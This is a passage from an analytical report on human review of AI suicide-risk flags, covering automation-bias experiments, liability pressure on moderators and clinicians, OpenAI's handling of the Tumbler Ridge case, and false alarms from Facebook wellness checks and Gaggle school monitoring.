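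Dividing by all 560 assessments makes the rate at which wrong advice misleads reviewers look low, because the total includes cases where the advice was correct. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial with 5,264 AI-assisted observations, in which the model's prediction was wrong 120 times. In 12 observations, adopting a wrong prediction reduced the pathologist's accuracy. That is 0.2% of all observations, but 10% of those in which the model was wrong. Overall, the assistance improved diagnoses more often than it worsened them.

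Reviewers who adopt one in ten of a model's errors do little damage when the model is wrong 2% of the time. They do far more on the invented platform, where almost every flag is false and following one in ten nearly tripled the false calls to the police. But the pathologists had good reason to trust their model, and moderators who see so many false flags might well trust theirs less.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 meta-analysis of experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues for the finding that combinations of people and AI frequently perform worse than one of the two would alone. A combination is more likely to succeed when the people are more accurate than the AI, or when the AI does only part of the task. To find out whether the first condition holds, a platform would have to compare its moderators' accuracy on flagged posts with its model's. Without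 the outcomes of wellness checks, it has little to measure them against.

### Experiments on moderators and raters

Much research on AI in content moderation measures whether users find it fair or trustworthy, which does not show whether moderators catch its errors. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) is more relevant because it tested how people classify illegal content with AI help when the AI is wrong. One form of support, which the paper calls Evaluative AI, reduced their reliance on wrong suggestions. But the participants acted as users reporting content under the European Union's Digital Services Act, so a moderator could still correct their mistakes.

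The most direct evidence comes from *Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024), in which Calabrese, Neves and colleagues tested 25 experienced professional moderators at Snapchat. Each moderator judged 800 posts without help, 800 shown with the policy rule each post had supposedly broken, and 800 with the offending phrases tagged, for example as the target of an attack or as a dehumanizing comparison. In every set, 10% of the posts were harmless. In the two sets with help, the harmless posts came with a false explanation of how they broke the rules, and another 10% of posts were hateful but came with the wrong explanation.

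The false explanations did not significantly change the moderators' accuracy, either on the harmless posts or on the hateful ones with wrong explanations. The tagged phrases saved the moderators 1.34 seconds per post, on an average of about 18 seconds. Most moderators seem to have treated the help as optional. In a survey afterwards, 80% said they had looked at the policy rule only when in doubt, and 12% said they had ignored it. Some also criticised the tagged phrases as inaccurate.

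This is the most encouraging result in the literature covered here for companies that promise human review. Experienced people who know their rules can apparently disregard a false explanation. Crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, may be easier to sway. Calabrese and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Wang and colleagues in which wrong explanations could change crowdworkers' minds about whether a post was hateful. They add that non-professionals often change their minds about the same post even without new information.

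The Snapchat result is hard to apply to suicide flags for three reasons. First, the moderators never saw a numerical score. Second, nine in ten posts broke the rules, so agreeing with the system was usually correct, whereas fewer than one flag in a hundred is true on the invented platform. Third, the experiment compared posts with and without explanations, in sets that contained equal amounts of hate speech. It therefore measured the effect of adding an explanation, and could not detect whether moderators were influenced simply by knowing that a post had come up for review as a likely violation.

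Google DeepMind's experiments come closer to testing a visible score. Jain and colleagues asked paid online raters to decide whether sentences written by an AI model were factually accurate. An AI fact-checker working alone was right 87.7% of the time, and individual raters were right 75.1% of the time. The researchers then focused on the 280 sentences the fact-checker was least confident about. It was right on only 60.5% of these, while a majority vote of unaided raters was right on 71.3%. Many platforms would want to send such uncertain cases to a person.

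Separate groups of raters saw different parts of the AI fact-checker's output for these sentences. Unaided raters were right on 71.3% of the sentences the AI had judged correctly and 61.5% of those it had got wrong. Raters who saw only the AI's search results and the evidence it had selected did better when the AI was right (79.3%) and no worse when it was wrong (64.0%). Raters who also saw its reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong.

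A verdict with only a confidence figure also misled raters when the AI was wrong, but a verdict alone had no statistically clear effect. A "high risk" label beside a suicide-risk score has the same form as a verdict with a confidence figure. The raters were misled even though they saw a warning on screen that the predicted rating could be incorrect, and the AI's confidence on all of these sentences was 62% or lower. A suicide-risk score high enough to trigger a flag would look far more certain.

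With practice, raters' unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% by a later round. The selected evidence no longer helped them, and the full output with its verdict and confidence made them significantly less accurate than they were unaided. As raters improve, they make more correct judgements that a less accurate AI can lead them to change.

Wrong advice harmed these raters and not the Snapchat moderators, possibly because their tasks differed. The moderators could compare the words of a post with a policy they knew well. The raters had to establish facts that the sentence did not contain, so they had more use for help and a weaker basis for rejecting it. Suicide review resembles both tasks. The moderator may know the rules but has to judge what a stranger intends to do, and can't confirm that from what is on the screen.

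Seeing a model's prediction can also leave accuracy roughly unchanged. In *ComplLLM* (2026), 232 online participants judged whether conversations with a chatbot were toxic. All of them saw how one group of earlier annotators had labelled each conversation. With a strong model's prediction added, 48.2% of judgements were correct, compared with 49.8% without it. Short descriptions of cues that the earlier annotators tended to miss raised the figure to 60.9%. The participants evidently made poor use of an informative prediction, though these averages combine cases where it was right with cases where it was wrong.

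Other experiments used tasks with no single right answer. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 crowdworkers label excerpts from community discussions by theme. Workers who saw labels suggested by a language model adopted many of them. They did not work faster, but most of the assisted groups reported more confidence. This suggests that the labels changed what workers believed, since workers who privately disagreed with the labels they adopted would have had little reason to feel more confident.

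Schroeder and colleagues then evaluated the language model against the assisted labels, and its measured performance went up. The model had influenced those labels. A platform that judged its suicide model by how often moderators confirmed its flags would make the same error, and the model would look better the more its flags swayed the moderators.

There is also some evidence that a model can steer people towards particular words. In their main experiment, Lai and colleagues asked 240 crowdworkers to write keyword rules for when to trust a model that detects toxic comments, rather than to judge individual comments. Seeing the model's predictions helped people write better rules when the model suited the material, but the help was less reliable on Reddit comments, which differed from the model's training data. Participants who saw a list of the model's most important words wrote rules that,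 taken together, were less precise than those of people working without AI.

One common swear word was a fairly poor sign of toxicity on Reddit, where people also use it harmlessly. More than half of the participants in each group with AI support chose it as a rule for identifying toxicity, but it was not among the ten most popular choices of those working without AI. When screening for suicide risk, the equivalent might be "kill myself" in a complaint about homework. A tool that highlighted the phrase would draw the moderator's attention to the words that had misled the model.

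Sound suggestions can correct a moderator's own biases. For *Power Echoes*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) recruited 50 people to judge disputes between customers and merchants on a Chinese review platform. People working alone tended to favour the more powerful party in several ways. Suggestions labelled as AI-generated reduced most of these biases, but introduced one and strengthened another. But the researchers had prepared the suggestions from real moderators' judgements and made sure they were of high quality, so the experiment does not show how people respond to bad ones.

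### What may be different for suicide moderators

Calabrese and colleagues wrote in 2024 that published research with real content moderators was scarce, and their own experiment was about hate speech. AI has also improved since many of these experiments. The Pakistani physicians consulted ChatGPT-4o and most of Schroeder and colleagues' suggestions came from GPT-4, and newer models have long since surpassed both. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general difficulty for policymakers, because AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. A newer model would make fewer mistakes, but its mistakes might be more persuasive. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the related concern that fluent, assured language conveys more confidence than the answer deserves, and notes that the studies it identified did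 not test this directly.

Suicide reviewers may spend a different amount of time on each case than participants in the experiments did. With no help on the screen, the fastest Snapchat moderator averaged under 7 seconds per post and the slowest averaged 45. In the accounts described earlier, Facebook and Meta don't say how long reviewers spend on each suicide report, although Meta stresses speed. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not make experts abandon correct judgements more often, but when they did, their errors were larger. Those experts had formed an opinion before they saw the AI's. A hurried moderator who sees the flag first may never form one, so haste could have a greater effect.

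Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if an employer gives people an unreasonable workload, the resulting errors may fall outside automation bias, because nobody in that position could have checked. A moderator with seven seconds to read a long thread might approve a false alarm without trusting the model at all. The outcome for the person who posted would be the same as if the moderator had trusted it, but teaching the moderator to be more sceptical would not prevent the error.

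None of the experiments tested the effect of distressing material. Li and colleagues cite research in which heavy workloads impaired moderators' attention, and note that moderators may focus too much on some kinds of harmful content and become less sensitive to others. Reading about suicide all day might make moderators quicker to see danger, and so more likely to accept a false flag, or it might numb them to posts that should worry them.

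Because true cases are rare, moderators spend most of the day clearing false flags. This gives them good reason to become sceptical of the scores, which should weaken automation bias but may also lead them to dismiss a few real emergencies. They notice a false flag when the post is obviously harmless, like the complaint about homework, but when a harmless post is convincing enough to escalate, they rarely learn that it was a false alarm. They could therefore become good at dismissing the model's obvious mistakes without getting better at spotting the convincing ones that send police to someone's door.

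High stakes might make moderators read more carefully than crowdworkers who earn a small fee for each task. The stakes also change how much evidence a moderator requires before escalating a post. A moderator who thinks a missed suicide is far worse than a needless police visit may escalate a post they consider probably harmless, even if the score did not change their reading of it.

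## Why a reviewer may call police against their own judgement

Suppose a moderator opens the post about three exams in one week, reads the comments and concludes that the writer is tired and fed up. The system has scored the post 0.94. If the moderator closes the case and the writer dies that night, investigators will find the score, the time and the moderator's name in the log. The moderator therefore escalates the post, despite still thinking the writer is almost certainly safe.

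The score has changed what the moderator stands to lose by acting on their judgement, but not the judgement itself, so this is not automation bias. An anonymous survey could distinguish the two, because a moderator whom the score had persuaded would rate the post as dangerous, while one who was only protecting themselves would rate it as harmless. The company's records would show only that a reviewer confirmed a flag in both cases. Teaching moderators how often the model is wrong would do little for one who already thinks it is wrong.

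### The cut-off for calling

Escalating a post that is probably harmless is not always a mistake. Solving the earlier condition, p × B > (1 − p) × H, for the probability of danger p gives the cut-off above which a reviewer should call:

p > H / (H + B)

Here H is the harm of a needless visit and B is the benefit of reaching someone in danger. B is less than the value of a life because some people in danger would survive without a visit and some visits come too late.

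In the invented example, the independent reviewer cleared about 9,499 harmless posts and 18 dangerous ones, so a flagged post that this reviewer judges safe still has a 0.19% chance of real danger. If B is 50 times H, the cut-off is 1/51, or about 2%, and the reviewer should not call the police. But a reviewer who is thinking about blame might expect a missed death to be 1,000 times as bad for them as a needless visit. Their personal cut-off would then be 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, so they would call, even though they still put the danger at 0.19%.

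These weights are only illustrations. The table shows what happens at several others.

| Weight of a missed case relative to a needless visit | Cut-off | Post the reviewer judges safe (0.19%) | Post the reviewer judges dangerous (12.6%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 1 | 16.7% | No call | No call |
| 50 to 1 | 2.0% | No call | Call |
| 200 to 1 | 0.5% | No call | Call |
| 1,000 to 1 | 0.1% | Call | Call |

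The reviewer's reading of the post affects whether they call police only if the ratio is between about 7 and 528. The reviewer never calls below that range and always calls above it.

A stored record of the flag can push a reviewer past the threshold of 528 without adding any information about the person who posted. Suppose a missed death would bring 200 times as much blame as a needless visit if nobody could find out that the system had flagged the post, but 1,000 times as much if the flag is on file. The reviewer would then call the police only if the flag is on file.

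Some reviewers may believe that missing one person in danger is worse than 528 needless police visits. They would also call police every time, even without pressure. But a company that held this view would have no reason to let reviewers reject flags, so it could not honestly present human review as a protection against false alarms.

### Where the pressure comes from

If a reviewer dismisses a flag and the person dies, the family will want to know why nobody acted. A needless visit embarrasses or frightens someone who probably doesn't know which employee asked for it. Facebook rarely hears how a visit went, so its moderators can seldom find out that they sent police to someone who was fine.

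Even when a police visit ends in disaster, the blame may fall on someone other than the reviewer. Marks describes the death of John Albers, a high school student whom police shot in January 2018 after a 911 caller said he had threatened to kill himself during a video call. His mother's lawsuit accused the police of acting recklessly. If a needless visit has no consequences for the reviewer, H and the cut-off are both zero in their private calculation.

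Lawsuits add to this imbalance. Bond (2026) reported for NPR, in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, that people had already filed more than 30 suits against AI companies over suicides, mass shootings and other harms involving chatbot users, not counting 30 new complaints against OpenAI over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The new complaints named OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, but not the employees who had read the attacker's chats. Moderators probably have more reason to fear losing their jobs than being sued, though a company may well pass its worry about lawsuits on to its staff.

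Doctors are more exposed, since a patient's family can sue them for malpractice. Marks argues that this gives them a reason to follow predictions they doubt, and compares them to judges, who see the output of secret risk algorithms when they set bail and sentences. The judge still makes the decision, but the algorithm may influence it. Marks also points out that unnecessary confinement can be traumatic and may itself raise the risk of suicide, so a doctor who hospitalises someone to avoid a lawsuit may make things worse. Marks offers no data on how often the fear of being sued changes doctors' decisions.

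An override can also become evidence in a lawsuit. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a case in which a woman suing as Jane Doe alleges that OpenAI deactivated a man's account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. She says a human safety team reviewed the account the next day and restored it, although the chat logs named people he was targeting. The man later faced four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. If Doe's account is right, the reviewers made a bad mistake. But a reviewer who reads about the case may also conclude that disagreeing with the system is dangerous, since wrongly keeping the account closed would probably have led only to an appeal from one annoyed user.

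Written rules can make accepting a flag the default. If a reviewer can accept a flag with one click but has to justify rejecting it, rejecting takes longer and leaves a signed explanation that somebody may challenge after a death. Meta's policy of erring on the side of caution when it alerts parents also encourages reviewers to send alerts, because sending a doubtful one follows the policy, while a reviewer who withholds it has to explain why the case was not doubtful.

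Audits could make reviewers more or less likely to escalate. An auditor who looks mainly for dismissed flags with high scores will teach reviewers not to dismiss such flags, while one who also counts needless escalations as errors will give reviewers a reason not to escalate. Facebook gave no details of its audits, so outsiders cannot tell which kind its moderators faced. Quotas, even ones that only concern speed, could also encourage reviewers to agree with the AI, because agreeing is quicker when disagreement needs a written reason. Facebook and Meta mention no quota for escalations in their published descriptions.

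A second stage of review should be a safeguard, but it may add to the pressure to call police. In Facebook's 2018 arrangement, a first reviewer who had doubts could pass the post to the specialist team, which was easy and left the final decision to somebody else. To dismiss the post, the specialist then had to disagree with both the model's score and a colleague, and would be the last person to have looked at the case if it ended badly. If first reviewers protect themselves by escalating posts they think are harmless, specialists who take each escalation as a colleague's honest opinion will mistake it for evidence of risk.

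### What clinicians say about liability

The best evidence that scores create this kind of pressure comes from hospitals. *Implementing Machine Learning Models for Suicide Risk Prediction in Clinical Practice* (Bentley, Zuromski and colleagues, 2022) describes ten two-hour focus groups with a total of 40 clinicians at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston. Most were physicians, and 24 worked in psychiatry. They discussed how they assessed suicide risk and what they thought of using a model for it, then tried a prototype that showed an invented patient's risk score and the factors behind it.

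Liability was the most common concern about the models. It came up 39 times, in all ten groups, while the next most common concern, poor data in patients' records, came up 19 times, in six groups. Many of the clinicians worried they would be held legally responsible if they chose not to hospitalise a patient the model had categorised as high risk and the patient then attempted suicide or died. In six groups, clinicians also mentioned risk and liability as part of their existing work with suicidal patients, so the model would add to a fear many of them already had.

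Clinicians in six groups expected the model to increase emergency evaluations or inpatient admissions. Bentley and colleagues suggest that anxiety and fear of liability could be part of the reason. That would be pressured action on a large scale, but the clinicians were predicting the effects of a tool the hospital had not yet introduced. They were also a convenience sample, and the researchers had invited several of them for their interest or experience in suicide prevention. Participants in seven groups had the opposite worry, that clinicians would get so many alerts that they would stop paying attention to them.

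Some of the clinicians in a second study had worked with a model. In *Clinical implementation of suicide risk prediction models in healthcare*, Yarborough, Stumbo and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 clinicians and 10 administrators in three American health systems. Kaiser Permanente Northwest was still considering a model. Kaiser Permanente Washington was testing one that put a flag in a clinician's schedule beside patients above the 95th percentile for risk. HealthPartners, based mainly in Minnesota and Wisconsin, gave its case managers a weekly list of people in the top 2.5% for risk and expected the managers to contact them.

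Clinicians feared being sued for ignoring the model or acting on it too slowly. They also saw information from the model differently from a patient's notes or questionnaire answers. Since the model draws on the same records, this distinction makes more sense as a worry about what a lawyer could later prove than as a concern about the patient. A doctor may plausibly have overlooked a line in a long file, but it is harder to excuse ignoring an alert.

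One clinician in Washington spoke of needing both to make the right decision and to have the reasons for it on record. Another thought that being the only person with access to the score would be "a major liability", and that sharing it with a care team would reduce the risk or at least spread it. A clinician at Kaiser Permanente Northwest wondered who would be liable if a flagged patient died while the clinician was off sick for a few days and had made no judgement about the patient.

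The nearest thing to a documented case of a reviewer acting against their own judgement comes from a HealthPartners case manager. The same people kept reappearing on the list, including some the case manager already spoke to about suicide twice a month, and the case manager felt pressure to make extra calls to them that had little purpose. The health system then added a note telling staff to use their discretion, which "kind of took the pressure off". The case manager's view of these patients had not changed, so the relief came from being allowed to act on that view.

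The example is limited because the case manager said only that another call would not help these patients, not that they were safe. An unnecessary phone call from a case manager is also much less harmful than an unexpected police visit.

No moderator appears to have said publicly that they sent police to someone they believed was safe. It may happen unreported, since few moderators have described their suicide work in any detail and company records would not reveal it. The claim that moderators do this therefore rests on their incentives and on what clinicians say about their own incentives.

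The comparison with clinicians is imperfect. A clinician has a licence to lose and is often known by name to the patient's family, while a moderator is usually anonymous to the person who posted and has less to fear from a court. But a clinician who doubts a flag can respond without doing anything drastic, by asking the patient how they are, phoning a relative or booking another appointment. A moderator can show the person a helpline number or pass the case to a specialist, who, if still unsure, has few options between leaving the person alone and asking for a wellness check.

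### When managers stop a referral

Pressure can also discourage reviewers from calling police. The best-known example is OpenAI's handling of the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who killed eight people in and near Tumbler Ridge on February 10, 2026 and then killed herself. The case concerned violence to others, and OpenAI had a separate policy of not referring self-harm to the police. It is still relevant to suicide review because it shows that the people who read a conversation may not be those who decide how to respond.

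OpenAI vice-president Ann O'Leary (2026) wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that an automated system detected Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025 and that people then reviewed it. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police, because it had not found "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold. Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting.

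The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* and Fortune (2026) disagree about who decided not to alert the authorities. Both draw on reporting by the Wall Street Journal, and both say that about a dozen employees discussed whether to do so. Fortune reports that the staff themselves decided against it, while The Decoder reports that management did. The difference matters here because reviewers who talked each other out of a referral would have been using their judgement, however badly it turned out, while reviewers whom managers overruled would have had no power to act on theirs.

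People suing OpenAI take the second view. They allege that the company's investigations team found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), and that the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR this was false. He said Chris Lehane, who leads global affairs, had no part in the original decision, that the investigators do not report to Lehane, and that political and public relations factors played no role. In the statement Bond quotes, Kwon does not say whether any investigators recommended a referral.

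British Columbia makes a similar allegation in its own lawsuit but does not rely on a public relations motive. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports the province's claim that the reviewers recommended a referral and that OpenAI's leaders declined because the case did not meet a "higher threshold". The court has yet to test these claims. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI is also fighting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to hand over documents.

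Other evidence suggests a wider disagreement inside the company. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user* summarises another Wall Street Journal report, about a meeting in the summer of 2025 at which staff reviewed about ten cases to decide when OpenAI should contact the police. The company was then referring about 15 to 30 cases a year. Investigators reportedly wanted to refer far more, while the legal team argued for users' privacy. OpenAI said that too much enforcement could cause harm, such as distress to a young person and their family when police arrive unannounced.

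The two groups could have agreed about how dangerous each user was and still disagreed about whether to call, because they weighted H and B differently and so had different cut-offs. The managers' concern about H was reasonable. One user they reportedly declined to refer was a Texas teenager who had role-played shooting up his school and uploaded pictures of himself with a gun and a map of the building. Employees know of no violence he has committed since. This does not prove that the managers were right, because a referral can be justified even if most people like him never attack anyone. But if police had visited him and found nothing, few people outside his family would have heard about it, whereas Tumbler Ridge became international news.

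O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had later made its criteria more flexible, with help from mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts, because a user might be about to commit violence without discussing the target, means and timing in a chat. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. In the letter, dated February 26, 2026, O'Leary wrote that the change was made "several months ago", so the company had apparently loosened its rules before the shooting. O'Leary did not say whether OpenAI had then reviewed older cases. Solomon said afterwards that it would, but BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that the company did not specifically confirm this to the news site.

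OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the process as it stood in April. Trained staff look at a flagged conversation in context and may dismiss it, act against the account or escalate it. More serious cases are then investigated using "structured criteria", with experts helping on difficult ones, and OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. The company does not say there who decides when the investigators and their managers disagree.

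OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). At that pace it would make at least 800 a year, roughly 27 to 53 times the earlier number. The two figures come from different sources and may not count the same things, and ChatGPT's user base and the danger its users pose may also have changed. Still, an increase this large suggests the company now calls the police at a much lower probability of danger than it used to.

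It is harder to say how much of the increase is due to fear of blame, because a count of referrals doesn't show why employees made them. The criteria had changed before the shooting, but the lawsuits, Altman's public apology and the meetings with ministers all came afterwards, and all concerned a call to police that OpenAI did not make. An employee deciding on a borderline case in late 2026 would know this. They might refer more cases because the old threshold was too high, which would be an improvement, or because they fear being held responsible for another shooting like Tumbler Ridge.

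### The case for binding rules

Rules can put pressure on reviewers, but without them, the outcome for the user who posted depends on which reviewer opens the case. If two moderators both put the danger at 0.19%, one with a ratio of 50 to 1 would leave the user alone, while one with a ratio of 1,000 to 1 would call the police. A binding rule could set one cut-off for all reviewers. It could also protect users from a reviewer who is careless, tired or dismissive of people who talk about suicide.

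Clinicians' judgement sometimes needs correcting. A HealthPartners case manager interviewed by Yarborough and colleagues said they had not always asked people directly about suicidal thoughts before the programme began, and that some of the answers surprised them when they started to ask. An administrator at Kaiser Permanente Northwest described clinicians who objected to making a safety plan for patients with a moderate score on a standard suicide questionnaire, because the suicidal behaviour was long past and the patients had come about something else. The administrator thought these patients really were at risk. If so, a rule that made clinicians act against their own judgement would have been good for the patients.

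Many clinicians want rules as well. In eight of Bentley and colleagues' ten groups, people asked for standard procedures for responding to the model and documenting what they had done. They were less sure that the software should recommend specific interventions. Nine comments were against this and seven were in favour, although those in favour came from more groups (four, compared with three). A standard procedure can also protect clinicians, who can point to it if a patient dies after they followed it properly.

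Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that the Tumbler Ridge shooting exposed the risks of letting AI companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats. Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI* reports that British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, also said companies could not be left to regulate themselves. The province's lawyers argue that a single phone call to the RCMP could have prevented the attack. Law professor Michael Geist (2026) takes a different view in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*.

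A legal duty to report would stop managers from suppressing a referral that their staff thought necessary. But if the law punished companies for failing to report and did nothing about needless reports, it would increase the imbalance that pushes reviewers to call. Companies would have good reason to report anything that might later look like a warning, and a reviewer who thought a user was harmless would find it even harder to persuade anyone.

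Much therefore depends on whether a rule also protects reviewers who decide not to call. "Escalate every post with a score above 0.9" leaves the reviewer nothing to decide. "Call the police only if the reviewer finds signs of a plan or of an attempt in progress" relies on the reviewer's judgement and gives them a way to justify not calling. But such a rule can fail. OpenAI's staff had a demanding standard that gave them a defensible reason not to call, and they applied it to someone who later killed eight people.

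HealthPartners found a workable compromise by requiring case managers to phone the people on the list but letting them decide whether to repeat the questionnaire with someone who had recently completed it. Staff had this narrow exception in writing. A platform could similarly state that a moderator who has read the whole thread and recorded a reason may reject a flag at any score, and will not face discipline if the decision later proves wrong. It would also have to keep that promise after a death, when the pressure to blame someone would be greatest.

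## How often reviewed alarms are false, and what happens when police are sent

A platform that promises not to punish moderators for reasonable mistakes still has to find out which decisions were mistakes. To check an alarm that a reviewer approved, it has to learn what the police, a parent or a teacher found when they reached the person. Facebook rarely learned this. Schools can find out more easily because they can talk to the student, so the most useful figures on reviewed alarms come from software that monitors school accounts.

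### Facebook's count of wellness checks

In MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk*, Antigone Davis, Facebook's global head of safety, says the detection software led the company to contact emergency responders in about 100 cases in its first month and 3,500 in its first year. The first-year total, about ten a day, excludes Europe, where Facebook had not deployed the system, and any check that began with a worried user's report.

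Davis cited the increase as a sign that the technology was working well and improving fast, but the count would also have risen if Facebook had lowered the threshold or if its reviewers had stopped rejecting flags. The company would not disclose the more important figure, which is how many of the 3,500 were real emergencies. It may not have known, since its spokeswoman told Marks that first responders seldom report back. Davis defended the secrecy by saying that too much detail could let people "play games with the system". That is a fair reason to hide the detection rules but a weak reason to hide the share of visits that found someone in danger, because knowing that share would not help anybody fool the software.

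The other published counts are hard to reconcile. Card wrote in September 2018 that Facebook had worked with first responders on more than 1,000 wellness checks since the effort began. At ten a day, the total could not have risen from there to 3,500 in the roughly two months before Davis spoke. Either Card's figure was old, or one figure is for requests and the other is for completed visits. Brown (2019) notes in Reason magazine that by February 2019 Facebook was telling CNN it had helped with "thousands" of checks worldwide.

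Meta's most recent figure is 19,000 referrals from Facebook and Instagram in a year, or about 52 a day. It covers an extra platform and may include cases that users reported, so it does not show how much the software's share has grown. If half of those referrals were unnecessary, emergency services responded to about 9,500 false alarms in a year. If the referrals were only as accurate as the independent reviewer's calls in the invented example, the number would be about 16,600. Nothing Meta has published in the accounts covered here rules out either figure.

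*AI-based Suicide Alerts and Self-harm Surveillance* criticizes how little information there is about what Facebook means by a "wellness check", including whether it shares a person's location with responders. Davis partly answered this by saying that staff also use AI to locate people so that they can contact the right emergency team. The software therefore still affects the response after a reviewer decides to call, and a location error could send police to the wrong address even if the decision was correct.

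In December 2018, The New York Times used police records to examine what happens when police are sent. In one case, an officer found a woman whom Facebook had reported as a suicide risk. She denied having suicidal thoughts, but the officer still believed she might harm herself. He told her she had to go to a hospital, either voluntarily or in police custody, and drove her there for a mental health evaluation.

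Neither her denial nor the trip to the hospital shows whether the alarm was false. A suicidal person has good reasons to deny being suicidal to a police officer. The officer was in effect one more reviewer, with the great advantage of being able to talk to her, but he was open to the same two failures as a moderator. Facebook's call may have affected how he heard her denial, and if he had left and she had died, he would have been the last person to see her and do nothing. A company that counted hospital evaluations as confirmed emergencies would be using a result of its own alarm as evidence that the alarm was right.

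### What schools find when they follow up an alert

Thousands of American school districts use software such as Gaggle and Lightspeed Alert to look for signs that students might hurt themselves or others. Gaggle says that "trained safety professionals" check flagged material for false positives before reporting it to the school, according to an article in the AI Incident Database, a collection of reports about harm involving AI. Students in Lawrence, Kansas, who are suing their school district over the software, allege that third-party contractors do these reviews.

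Gaggle alerted the Lawrence school district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, according to data the Associated Press got through a public records request (Lurye, 2025, *Schools are using AI to spy on students*). School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 false alarms from homework.

If Gaggle's reviewers work as the company describes, they approved nearly 800 alerts that a second human check rejected. The homework alarms reflect worst on Gaggle's reviewers, since a person who opens a school assignment can usually recognize it. Natasha Torkzaban, who graduated from Lawrence High School in 2024, said Gaggle flagged her for editing a friend's college essay because it contained the words "mental health".

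These figures cover alerts for every kind of concern, including nudity, so the error rate for suicide alerts alone could be higher or lower. School officials also judged which alerts were non-issues, and some students may have denied a real problem to avoid discussing it.

The figures also don't show how much Gaggle's reviewers contributed. Suppose the software flagged 12,000 items, of which 400 were real concerns, and the reviewers threw out 10,800 harmless ones. They would have raised the share of real concerns from about 3% to a third. If the software had flagged only 1,300 items, including the same 400 real concerns, and the reviewers had thrown out 100 harmless ones, they would have raised the share only from about 31% to a third. The district would have received 1,200 alerts in both cases, so an outsider can't tell them apart without knowing how many flags the reviewers rejected. Lurye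 notes that technology companies closely guard even the rate of false alerts, which becomes public only if schools track it themselves.

The school has an advantage over Gaggle's reviewers because it knows things they do not. A teacher can say that the violent story was an assignment, and a counselor can ask the student about it. This fits the earlier point that a second check helps most when it brings new information. It also suggests that a platform's reviewers, who have nobody to ask, may let through a similar share of false alarms without finding out.

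Other districts' numbers depend heavily on the stage at which alerts were counted. In Vancouver, Washington, Gaggle raised alerts about almost 2,200 students in one year, or roughly one in ten, according to an investigation by the Associated Press and The Seattle Times reported in Value the Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*. At one arts school, the share was about one in four. In Polk County, Florida, which has more than 100,000 students, the school safety program received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts in four years, or roughly one a year for every 800 students.

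The eightyfold difference between the Vancouver and Polk County figures probably reflects what was counted rather than how safe the students are. The Vancouver figure probably includes everyone named in an alert, while the Polk figure includes only what reached the safety program. Companies' figures need the same care, because a platform could report a low rate of false alarms by counting only the cases that reached its most senior reviewers.

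The Polk County alerts led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations, about one for every seven alerts, under the Baker Act, a Florida law that lets authorities force people who pose a risk to themselves or others to have a mental health evaluation. Like the escalations Facebook used to train its model, this figure reflects what people decided after receiving an alert. It doesn't measure how many alerts were accurate, because some of the 72 students may have been safe, and some of the others may have been in real danger but accepted help willingly.

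### How a false alarm turns into an arrest

Chele Pierce, a school counselor in Vancouver, defended alerts that turn out to be minor because they let her meet students she did not know and build a relationship with them. A two-thirds error rate might be tolerable if every false alarm ended with a friendly talk in a counselor's office, though students would still lose some privacy and some would feel accused. One girl at the arts school was called to the principal's office over a short story with a mildly violent scene. She was glad the school was being careful but thought it could be "a bit much".

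A false alarm in Tennessee had far worse consequences for a 13-year-old girl. Friends had teased her about her tan and called her Mexican, and when one of them asked about her plans for Thursday, she wrote, "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's." The remark triggered an alert from Gaggle, which her school used to monitor students' accounts, and police arrested her before the morning was over. According to her family, officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and she spent the night in a cell. A court then put her under house arrest for eight weeks, sent her to an alternative school for 20 days and required her to have a psychological evaluation.

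This case involved a threat to others. Since 2023, Tennessee has required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, and the accounts covered here describe no equivalent law for suicide. But a suicide moderator would recognise how responsibility passed from the company to the school. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school had not used the software as intended, and that he wished it had treated the remark as "a teachable moment". He was relying on the school to use its judgement, but the law gave it very little room to do so. The police received a report that had apparently been through both the company and the school.

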